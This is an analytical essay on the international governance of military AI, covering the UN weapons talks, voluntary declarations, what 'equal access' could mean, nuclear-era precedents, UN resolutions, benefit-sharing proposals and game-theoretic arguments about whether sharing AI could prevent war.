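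Russia is right that existing law applies. An attack that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians is illegal whether a person or a machine chose the target. The claim about reducing harm is also plausible for some weapons, since a drone that recognises a tank may miss less often than unguided artillery. But the requirement for control means little if each state can define control for itself. An army could set a search area, launch a hundred drones and claim that this counts as control. Austria similarly warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations."

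The United States asked for more time but didn't reject an instrument. It wanted several years of work, smaller groups on legal and technical problems, and voluntary exchanges about how states follow the law in practice. Some of the problems it raised are real, for example that states haven't settled when a change to a weapon's software should trigger a new legal review. But the CCW has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and weapons firms will have developed newer systems by the time a five-year process produces guidelines.

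India stressed that states face different security conditions and said that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research. India has fought wars with both of its nuclear-armed neighbours, so it has more to lose than New Zealand does from an agreement that they might break. Such differences in security may explain more of the disagreement than any legal argument does, since most of the seven states that proposed negotiations face no obvious threat of invasion.

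Supporters of a treaty replied mainly that time was running out. Mexico said that technology moves quickly and the law has to keep up. New Zealand argued that binding rules would set common standards and last longer than declarations. The Philippines objected to treating the subject as a matter for the great military powers, saying that autonomous weapons concern everyone. Panama, tired of the talks, proposed limiting any repeat of the old mandate to five days of meetings.

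Singapore raised the hardest problem for supporters of a binding treaty. It called such a treaty the gold standard for many states but doubted that one would be effective if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons stayed out. They could stay out if willing states wrote a treaty among themselves outside the CCW, as a group of states did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. That route is tempting because the CCW has not restricted another kind of weapon for 30 years. Its only new protocol in that time, from 2003, concerns clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

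A treaty without Russia, the United States and Israel would not stop them from using autonomous weapons, but it could discourage smaller states from buying them and make banks and suppliers more cautious. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel land mines had similar effects, although the United States, Russia and China never joined. But land mines had modest military value for most states. If autonomous weapons prove decisive in Ukraine, it will be much harder to keep states in a treaty that binds only those without such weapons. South Africa also warned in September that splitting the talks between forums would deepen the divisions.

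### Voluntary declarations

Some governments have tried to avoid this deadlock with promises that aren't legally binding. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which dozens of states have since endorsed, though not Russia or China. It covers military AI in general, including the recommendation software that the CCW talks leave out. States that endorse it agree to review weapons for legality, test systems throughout their use, train the people who operate them, and have senior officials oversee the applications with the most serious consequences. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

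These practices are sensible and resemble the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. The declaration was easy for the United States to propose because existing rules already required American forces to do most of what it called for. It does not forbid any weapon, and a state that ignores it faces no formal consequence.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in the same month. About 60 states endorsed a text at the second summit, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states attending did so, and neither the United States nor China was among them. This is evidence against the claim, often made by defenders of voluntary rules, that states will accept such rules when they refuse a treaty, because the A Coruña text was not binding and most of those attending still declined to endorse it.

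### What Trump and Xi agreed

The United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI, have also discussed its military uses directly. President Trump met President Xi Jinping in China during the week of the Geneva conference. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

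Without a text, it is unclear what the two leaders think they have accepted. An officer who approves a list of targets without time to read it is "involved", and so is a commander who launches a swarm and then stops supervising it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, supports the understanding but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions must stay with humans. To do that, governments would need concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or escalate a war, which he thinks analysts still lack.

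Even after the understanding, the US delegation in Geneva hesitated to accept a binding treaty, according to the Guardian, though it told the conference that the two leaders had discussed the need for human control. An unwritten promise between two leaders is quicker to make than a treaty among 128 states, but it is also easier to abandon, and neither government can show the other, or anyone else, what would count as breaking it.

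Earlier in 2026 Washington and Beijing had found another common aim, keeping powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs. Both have an interest in this, since a criminal group with a model that is good at hacking could attack either country. Restricting models would do less to keep autonomous weapons from such groups, because these weapons don't require a frontier model. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for rules on AI, says individuals, armed groups and criminals can easily buy or build them. The two governments would have to give up very little to pursue this aim, because both already have powerful models, and it doesn't settle which other states should be allowed to have them.

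## What equal access could mean

A government that asks for equal access to military AI may want permission to build it, a chance to buy it, or forces as good as its rival's. A powerful state can grant one of these and refuse the others. The United States, for example, could recognise every country's right to develop AI and still refuse to sell some of them the chips.

### Five senses of equality

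| Sense | What a state receives | What stays unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Equal right to develop | Freedom from any rule that forbids it to build what others may build | Money, engineers, chips and data |
| Equal freedom to buy | Permission to buy the same chips and models on the same terms | How much each state can afford |
| Equal use of a shared service | The same answers from a model that somebody else runs | Control of the model, and secrecy |
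| Equal military capability | Forces that perform about as well as anyone else's | Geography, allies and number of enemies |
| Equal share of benefits or protection | Money, medicines, software repairs, or a defence that others operate | The power to produce these things or withhold them |

An equal right to develop AI is the least demanding form of equal access for the leading states, because they hand nothing over. Chad and the United States would have the same right to train a frontier model, but only the United States could do it. The right matters more to a country like India, which might catch up and does not want a treaty to freeze the present ranking.

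Equal freedom to buy helps states that have money but no chip industry. Suppose an advanced chip costs $30,000. A state with $100 million could buy about 3,300 chips, and a rival with $10 billion could buy about 330,000. Ending every export control would not change that 100-to-1 ratio. The buyer would also need people and data. In *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, a report from the UN's disarmament research institute, Afina writes that participants at five regional meetings on military AI in 2025 complained of uneven access to technical expertise, data, infrastructure and institutional resources.

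With a shared service, a small state gets answers as good as a large state's without paying to train the model. But a general who asks the model to help plan an operation reveals the plan to whoever runs the service. The operator can also cut off access, and a drone cannot reach a model on a distant computer if the enemy has jammed its radio link. An international body could run the service instead of an American company. That would make favouritism less likely, but the computers would still be in some country that could seize them.

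The most demanding sense of equal access is equal military capability, and it conflicts with an equal right to develop. Weaker states would need more help than stronger ones, or the leading states would have to give something up. Any parity would soon disappear if the leading states were free to keep improving their own systems. Equal forces also would not make every state equally safe. If three neighbours have 1,000 drones each and two are allies, the third faces 2,000.

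Equal access could mean an equal share of the benefits or protection, which does not require anyone to hand over the technology. For example, any state can install the software patches from Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Money could be divided equally by state, which would give Luxembourg as much as India, or by person, which would give India about 2,000 times as much. Either way, the recipients depend on the provider's continued goodwill.

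### An international owner for atomic energy

The most radical offer of equal access came in 1946, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior official in the State Department, asked a group of experts how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer contributed many of its ideas.

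The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed taking dangerous nuclear work away from states, because making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve most of the same steps. If states owned the plants and merely promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to watch every plant for small diversions of material, and rivals would constantly suspect each other. Instead, an Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, and only it would run the plants that could produce bomb material. States and companies could still do safer work under licence, such as research with radioactive isotopes.

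This made violations much easier to recognise. The mere existence of a national uranium plant would break the rules, whatever its owners intended. Violations of a defensive-only rule are harder to recognise because states are allowed to keep the machines, and whether they comply depends on the machines' purpose.

Under the plan, states would have shared the benefits of atomic energy and lost the right to develop its dangerous parts for themselves. In case the system broke down, the experts wanted the authority's plants spread among countries. If a government seized the plants on its soil, there would still be others elsewhere, and the seizure would warn everyone else.

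The remaining inequality was in the transition. Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman had chosen to present the plan, put a revised version to the UN in June 1946. He added that violators must be punished and that no great power could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working. Days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban the bomb and destroy all stocks within three months of the ban taking effect.

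Either order would have left one side exposed. The American schedule would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory to outsiders while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet schedule would have required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

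An international owner could perhaps take over chip factories and the largest computing centres, which, like the nuclear plants of 1946, are big, expensive and few. Model weights would be harder to control. A government that seizes a nuclear plant does so in public and still has to make the bombs. A spy can copy weights without removing the originals and run the copy the same day, so the owner might lose its monopoly without knowing it.

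### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

After the failure of 1946, states settled for a less equal agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, sets different rules for two groups of members. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, are not required to disarm by any set date. All other members promise never to acquire such weapons and accept inspections.

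These members received two main promises in return. Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all members to help where they can. In Article VI, all members undertake to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The treaty thus gives its members an equal right to nuclear energy but not to nuclear weapons, an inequality that disarmament is meant to end.

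Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers an example of a shared service. In the 1960s engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The nuclear powers promised to make the benefits of such explosions available to the treaty's other members without discrimination, and to charge nothing for the research behind them. A state could have a harbour dug without ever holding the device. No state ever used the service, because interest in such explosions faded.

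Most states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to build them. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but today only nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes while they were members, though neither built a weapon. The treaty was not the only cause of this restraint, since American protection gave countries such as Germany and Japan another reason to do without nuclear weapons.

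Suppliers have partly kept Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They have sold reactors to many members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency helps poorer ones use nuclear techniques in medicine and farming. But in 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules, especially for plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Members without weapons complained that the new rules took back some of what Article IV had given them. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, which allowed India to import reactors while keeping its nuclear weapons, even though it had never joined the treaty.

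The weakest record is that of the nuclear powers on Article VI. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000, but the five have never negotiated together on eliminating them. China is expanding its arsenal, and nothing has replaced New START since it expired in February. A conference to review the treaty ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). In October, 150 states in a UN committee voted for a resolution calling on the nuclear powers to fully meet their disarmament obligations. China and Russia were among the seven that voted against it, and the United States and France abstained.

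The bargain's weak point was its timing. States without nuclear weapons had to show restraint immediately, under inspection, while the nuclear powers owed them negotiations but had no deadline for holding them. A government that received a similar offer on AI would do well to ask for the benefits at the start.

The trade would also be harder to define for AI than for nuclear technology. Power-station fuel is usually 3 to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs about 90%, so inspectors can measure the difference. But an engineer can retrain software that recognises farm vehicles in satellite images to recognise tanks, using the same chips. A state that gave up military AI in return for civilian AI would therefore still receive much of the technology it needed for military AI.

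### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

President Reagan offered to share the benefits of a missile defense system with the Soviet Union before the system existed. In July 1986 he wrote to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposing that before deploying a missile shield, either country would have to offer a plan to share its benefits and eliminate ballistic missiles. He repeated the offer when they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, that October.

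The American and Soviet notes of the meeting, which the National Security Archive published in 2006, show that Gorbachev did not take the offer to share the shield seriously. He pointed out that the United States would not share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or even milking machines with his country, and said that sharing the shield would be a second American revolution. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought its benefits could not be shared. He compared the shield to the gas masks that armies kept after the First World War, even though states had agreed not to use gas. The talks collapsed the next day because Gorbachev wanted research on the shield confined to the laboratory for ten years and Reagan refused.

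Reagan probably meant what he said, since he often returned to the idea against the wishes of some of his own officials. But the two men were discussing deployment after ten years, and Reagan's term ended in January 1989. His successors would not have had to honour the promise, and by then the United States might have had a working shield and little need for Soviet agreement. This is a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger.

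It was also unclear what the Soviet Union would receive. If American crews had operated the shield for both countries, Soviet cities would have depended on an enemy's decision to protect them. If the Americans had handed over the technology, Soviet engineers could have studied its sensors and software to learn how to defeat it. American generals would have resisted that. A country sharing a model that finds software flaws, or a program that distinguishes warheads from decoys, faces the same choice between operating the system for the other side and handing it over. The recipient can rely on the protection only if it understands the system, but that understanding may help it attack the country that shared it.

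Gorbachev's remark about milking machines suggests a reasonable test for offers to share military technology. A state that restricts a rival's access to ordinary technology is unlikely to share its best military technology later. It could make its promise more believable by relaxing those restrictions first. An American promise to share advanced military AI with China would fail this test today, because Washington limits which chips Chinese companies may buy.

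### What China asks for

China makes the broadest official claim to equal access. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi announced in October 2023, it claims that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology, in effect claiming an equal freedom to buy it.

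China's request on military AI is narrower. It accepts that states will develop AI for their legitimate defence, but wants all of them, "especially the major Powers", not to seek absolute military superiority through it. It also wants to reduce the risk of proliferation. China set out these views in a 2021 paper for the CCW and again in an April 2025 statement to the UN Secretary-General, who published it with those of other governments in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025).

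A ban on absolute superiority would limit the leader without giving anything to the states at the bottom. China would gain the most, because it is the state most likely to be second. It could keep its own lead over Vietnam or the Philippines unless those countries persuaded others that this lead was also "absolute". China has not offered to share its military AI with them.

The dispute with Washington is nonetheless about real power. In September 2026 China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). President Trump told the UN that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead. A government with that aim might share some benefits of AI, but it can hardly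 agree to equal military capability.

### What non-aligned states ask for

Many developing countries belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, which began during the Cold War as a group of states outside both blocs. Its members often demand fair access to technology. Six of them sent replies to the Secretary-General in 2025, and these differ on whether fair access includes military technology.

Egypt makes the clearest claim to military uses of AI. It wants developing countries to keep their right to benefit from these uses, and it asks for technology transfer and investment in people. It opposes "any type of discriminatory export controls", but accepts that states must balance their right to acquire AI against the danger of armed groups obtaining it. Egypt also wants the UN to focus more on offensive capabilities than on defensive ones. This shows some interest in limiting attack, but Egypt does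 not say how to distinguish the two.

Indonesia comes close to Egypt's view. It fears that AI could worsen imbalances in military power, and it calls for cooperation that includes technology transfer and joint research. The passage containing that call covers the benefits of both military and civilian AI. Indonesia also wants every state to have an equal voice in writing the rules, though a state could gain that voice and still have no AI chips.

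India, Pakistan and Iran claim access only for civilian or peaceful uses. India objects to restrictions on technologies used for development. Pakistan wants equal access to the peaceful uses of AI and proposes limits on military uses, such as a ban on using AI against the systems that control nuclear weapons. Iran supports only peaceful applications but adds that armed forces can benefit from these too, which could include many military uses.

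Peru asks for rules that guarantee both the non-proliferation of AI-based military technology and equitable access to knowledge and technological capabilities. Most governments would like both, but the chips and skills that Peru wants to spread are largely the same ones used to build military AI, so each supplier would have to choose between the two requests.

These states may ask mainly for civilian access because it is easier to defend in public than military access. Egypt's neighbours, for example, are unlikely to welcome a demand that Egypt receive better targeting software. States that call for equality often want it with more powerful states, and few governments want their rivals to be entitled to the same access.

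### The UN resolutions on military AI

The UN General Assembly has made different promises in its resolutions on civilian and military AI. It did not take up military AI until 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Earlier that year, it adopted two resolutions on civilian AI. The United States led the March resolution, which more than 120 other states backed and the Assembly adopted without a vote, as Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports. China led the July resolution, which urged states to help developing countries gain access to AI and had the support of 140 countries, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026).

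The Netherlands and South Korea, which hosted the first two REAIM summits, proposed the first resolution on military AI, 79/239. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. It expressly excludes civilian AI.

In one paragraph of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), states promise to close the gaps between countries in "responsible" military AI. The word "responsible" greatly narrows that promise. The Assembly also asks states to help developing countries voluntarily, by exchanging good practices and lessons on using military AI responsibly. A poor state might receive a course on how to test a targeting program or review a weapon's legality, but it gets no claim to the program or the weapon.

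That help could still be useful. An army that buys a cheap recognition system without knowing how to test it may kill civilians or its own soldiers, and training would reduce that danger without spreading the technology further. But it does little for a state that objects to its rival having better weapons.

The Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, in December 2025 by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The main new step was only a three-day informal meeting in Geneva in 2026 for states to exchange views.

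The United States and Israel had supported the 2024 resolution. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports the American explanation that the new text risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". The three days of informal talks it proposed fall far short of centralized control. The objection makes more sense as a refusal to let the UN take up the subject at all. American diplomats argued much the same in October 2026, when they called the UN the wrong place to debate military superintelligence, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

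Russia voted against the military resolution in 2025 but has promoted wider access to civilian AI. On 25 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft that warns against letting a few companies and states monopolise AI and calls for giving developing countries wider access. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua sponsored it with Russia, and the drafters left out military uses, Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* reports.

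The vote was 79 to 57. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47. Brazil, China, Egypt, India and Iran voted in favour, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected, and the full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

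Many of the governments that did not vote in favour had accepted the American and Chinese texts of 2024, so the close vote does not show that half the world opposes wider access. Russia probably lost votes because of its war in Ukraine and its choice of co-sponsors. Still, Russia gives up little by championing equal access when the text does not affect its own weapons.

### Chips for Peace and benefit-sharing

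Researchers have worked out more detailed bargains than diplomats have. Cullen O'Keefe, of the Institute for Law & AI, published *Chips for Peace* in Lawfare in 2024. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's offer in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its allies make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI in their own countries to protect public safety and global security.
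- They would share the benefits of safe frontier systems widely, especially with states that would otherwise gain little.
- They would act together to keep states outside the agreement from undermining these efforts.

The commitments support each other. Companies will resist safety rules if competitors abroad can ignore them, so members need a way to restrain outsiders. Control over advanced chips provides one. Outsiders will resent that control unless they get something from it, so members share the benefits.

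O'Keefe's plan resembles the Non-Proliferation Treaty without Article VI, the disarmament clause. The leading states would accept regulation but would not promise to give up their lead. This avoids a promise they might break, but offers less to a government that worries more about its neighbour's army than its own economy. The safety rules would also miss much military AI unless governments applied them to their own laboratories as well as private companies.

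*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, looks more closely at what states could share. It defines benefit-sharing as efforts to widen access to AI's economic and social benefits, so equal military capability is not among its aims. It describes three methods, which correspond to different senses of equal access.

States could share the resources for building and running AI, such as computing power and data. This gives the recipient the most independence, but these resources are also the easiest to divert to military work. States could instead widen access to finished systems, for instance by paying for poorer countries to use a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can then refuse dangerous requests, but the recipient depends on the developer. Or states could transfer part of the money that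 AI companies earn. This spreads no technology directly, but the recipient gets no say over the technology and could still spend the money on weapons.

The choice depends on why a state wants access. Money may be enough for a government that wants to pay for hospitals, but one that fears that a foreign supplier could switch off its tax system will want its own chips and an open-weight model. Dennis and colleagues list this kind of technological self-determination among the reasons for sharing, along with economic growth and better relations between states.

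Most of these proposals stop at civilian benefits, or treat the military side as something to limit:

| Proposal | What states would share | Does it cover military use? |
|---|---|---|
| China's initiative and military papers | The right to develop AI and freedom to buy it | Asks for restraint, offers no sharing |
| Egypt's submission | Technology, training and the benefits of military AI | Yes |
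| Resolution 79/239 | Good practices and lessons learned | Yes, but shares no weapons or models |
| Russian draft of 2026 | Wider access for developing countries | Leaves it out |
| Chips for Peace | Benefits of safe frontier systems | Offers no military equality |
| Benefit-sharing (Dennis and colleagues) | Resources, access to systems, or money | No, economic and social benefits only |

A civilian programme can change the military balance. The Jetson computers in two of the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia are the kind of board a donor might give to a technical college. If the donor gave 10,000 of them to the colleges of two hostile neighbours, the programme would be equal and entirely civilian on paper, but the neighbour with a drone factory would gain far more militarily.

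## Whether sharing would offset the dangers of a concentrated lead

The best reason for a leading government to give up part of its advantage in military AI would be that the advantage endangers everyone, including that government. A large lead could do harm in three ways. The leader could coerce weaker states, a rival that expected to fall behind could attack while it still had a chance, and the leader's own government could use the technology to control its citizens. Sharing might prevent the rival's attack. It would help weaker states only if it left them independent, and it would do almost nothing for the leader's own citizens.

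### How large the lead is

Outsiders cannot easily rank states by military AI, so researchers usually compare computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs and production records, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) reports that the United States had 9.2 of the world's 13.8 gigawatts of AI data centre power capacity in 2024, or 67%, and that public plans would raise its share to 73% by 2030.

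| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power since 2022, by where it ended up | 72% | about 10% |
| Power capacity of AI data centres in 2030, from public plans | 73% | 5% |
| "Intelligent computing" capacity, from a Chinese institute | 31% | 39% |

The 5% for China is probably too low, because outsiders know little about Chinese plans. Federal Reserve staff (2026) left China out of a similar forecast for that reason. The last row, which *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) takes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, may count many weaker chips. Its figure is hard to reconcile with the supply of advanced chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia this year.

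Smuggling does not close the gap either. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The world total was about 20 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Even if the customs records missed every smuggled chip, the higher figure would add only about 8 percentage points to China's share of the total.

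Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five frontier AI developers with the most computing power, all of them American, used less than half of what was in operation, with OpenAI using 10 to 15%. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power is growing faster than the industry's. If they together hold 20% of the world total and keep growing a third faster than it, they will have about 40% in two and a half years.

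These figures are more relevant to some military uses than others. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia carried computers that anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars, and an American lead in data centres does not stop them. The lead matters where strength depends on a frontier model, as it does in finding software flaws or sifting large amounts of intelligence, though an army can have the best model and still use it badly.

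### Armies that rent their AI

A leading state can coerce a weaker one without threatening war if the weaker state's army runs on the leader's services. In 2022, Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian ships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate SpaceX's Starlink service in the area. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) pairs this with a case from this year's war between the United States and Iran, in which the satellite company Planet Labs withheld its images of the conflict zone indefinitely at the White House's request. Customers could not overrule either the businessman's decision or the one the government requested.

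Countries that try to build their own AI often replace dependence on foreign models with dependence on foreign chips and servers. Gupta writes that 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers, and that all 38,000 chips in its national programme are foreign. South Korea has committed $75 billion to building its own AI, but its model runs on Nvidia chips. Such a state knows what its model can do but cannot be sure that next year's chips will arrive.

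A supplier could also weaken a service without admitting it, by slowing replies or substituting an older model, which Gupta calls a soft kill switch. The essay gives no example of a supplier doing this, but an army in the middle of an operation would have trouble proving it. If two states at war used the same provider, the company's decisions about service could help one side win.

Whether sharing would reduce this danger depends on what the leader shares. Giving states equal access to a service would make it worse, because more armies would come to rely on the supplier. A state that holds the model weights and owns the chips is much safer, at least until the model is out of date or the chips wear out.

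Coercion is limited because every cut-off gives other customers a reason to look for another supplier. But the main alternative is China, whose law requires companies to cooperate with the security services, so switching suppliers would mostly change who could cut a state off. Gupta would prefer contracts that forbid suppliers to withdraw during a war. The leader would give up far less this way than by handing over its technology. But such a contract would offer little protection if the supplier's own government ordered it to stop, which is what customers have most reason to fear.

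### Power over citizens at home

A government that wants to watch or repress its population has always needed many people to help, and some of them refuse. AI that could read everyone's messages or direct police drones would reduce the number of people whose consent the government needs. Giving foreign governments the same systems would not protect the leading country's citizens from this, and it would expose other populations to the same danger, especially where courts and newspapers are weak.

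Companies offer only limited protection. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company tried to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Gupta reports that OpenAI stepped in within hours. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in one court, but another declined to suspend the designation during the case. One company's refusal has little effect if a competitor will take the contract, so citizens have to rely mainly on courts and legislatures. It would help to require parliamentary approval before security services can use data that the state collected to pay benefits.

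### Why a rival might attack early

The best argument for sharing is that it could make a rival less likely to attack. War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree about who would probably win should both prefer a settlement that reflects the likely result. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that one reason they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem, which means that neither can be sure the other will keep its promises. This problem made Reagan's promise to share missile defence hard to believe, and it can also lead a declining state to attack a rising one.

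In Fearon's account, a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival can dictate terms, even if it does not expect an invasion. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could not have reassured them by promising restraint, because Austria could not have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

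A numerical example shows how sharing could help. Suppose everything in dispute between a leader and a laggard is worth 1 now and 4 later. The laggard would win a war with probability 0.5 now but only 0.2 later. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1 for every unit of value at stake.

If the laggard attacks now, it can expect 5 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. If the laggard keeps the peace, the most the leader can give it today is everything in dispute, which is worth 1. Later, the laggard could expect only 4 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.4 from war, and a leader that can set the terms will offer no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4 to the laggard, so it attacks. Both sides could have done better under peace, because war reduces the total they can divide from 5 to 4.

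Now suppose the leader shares enough of its AI to keep the laggard's later chance of winning at 0.4. The laggard's future is then worth 4 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.2, and peace can give the laggard up to 2.2.

| | Laggard gets | Leader gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Peace without sharing | at most 1.4, so it attacks | nothing, because peace fails |
| Peace with sharing | 2.0 to 2.2 | 2.8 to 3.0 |

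The leader gains too. It has to give the laggard only 0.8 today to bring the total to 2.0, and it keeps 0.2 now and 2.8 later. Fearon sees something similar in older European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too so that they would not attack it.

But sharing helps the leader only if the threat of attack is real. If the laggard would never attack now, a leader that shared nothing could keep everything today and concede 0.4 later, for a total of 4.6. Sharing would lower that total by 1.6. On these numbers, a leader that cannot tell whether its rival would attack should share only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 62%. Probably few governments would be willing to arm a rival they thought so likely to attack.

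The result also depends on who sets the terms later. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) lets the stronger state promise anything up to the point where it would rather fight. War later would be worth 4 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 2.8 to the leader, so it could credibly leave the laggard 1.2. Peace would then be worth up to 2.2 to the laggard even without sharing, and the laggard would have no reason to attack. On this more hopeful assumption, the laggard's later chance has to fall below 0.15 before it would do better by attacking.

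### Whether the laggard would believe the offer

Sharing can create a commitment problem of its own. In 1939 Stalin demanded small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and a war followed that Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid. A leading state that shares military AI would similarly worry that the laggard could use its new strength to demand more.

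Powell shows that if each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, the two sides can keep adjusting the terms and need not fight, but a sudden large change can make war worthwhile. Handing over the weights of a frontier model might be such a change. The leader could never take the weights back, so a rival would trust that transfer, but the leader would also be most afraid to make it. Renting out computing time is a much smaller step, but the leader could end the rental as soon as it felt safe, so the laggard has little reason to rely on it.

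### Whether the shift is large and visible

All of this matters only if falling behind in AI would greatly reduce a state's chance of winning a war. According to Powell, a state that cares mostly about the long run attacks if the fall in its chance of winning, multiplied by the share of what is at stake that survives a war, is larger than the share the war destroys. A fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, but no fall is large enough if war would destroy half.

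A nuclear war between the United States and China would destroy far more than half of what either government values. The laggard in the example would not fight if losses from war were 0.3 per unit instead of 0.1, because fighting would then bring it only 1.0, no more than it could get from today's concessions. China is therefore unlikely to start an all-out war just because its AI models are worse. A lead that threatened China's second-strike capability would be more dangerous, because China might then expect to lose its protection against any demand.

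*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that the risk of war will be significant as one state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. That could be right if such a system transformed a country's forces within months. But armies usually take years to adopt new technology, and a slow shift gives both sides time to adjust.

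The laggard also has to see the shift coming. Satellites can photograph a data centre and customs records show some of the chips, but a better training method leaves no such trace. Governments have misjudged each other badly even when they had much less to hide. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan understood the two armies better, but it could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. Fearon uses this example to illustrate his other cause of war, private information that a state has reasons to hide or misrepresent.

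A leader in AI would be in Japan's position. It might want to show a nervous rival that its systems were less powerful than rumoured, but doing so would reveal their weaknesses. A rival that cannot see the leader's capabilities may miss a real shift in power and stay at peace, or it may imagine a shift that has not happened and attack.

### Sabotage as a cheaper option

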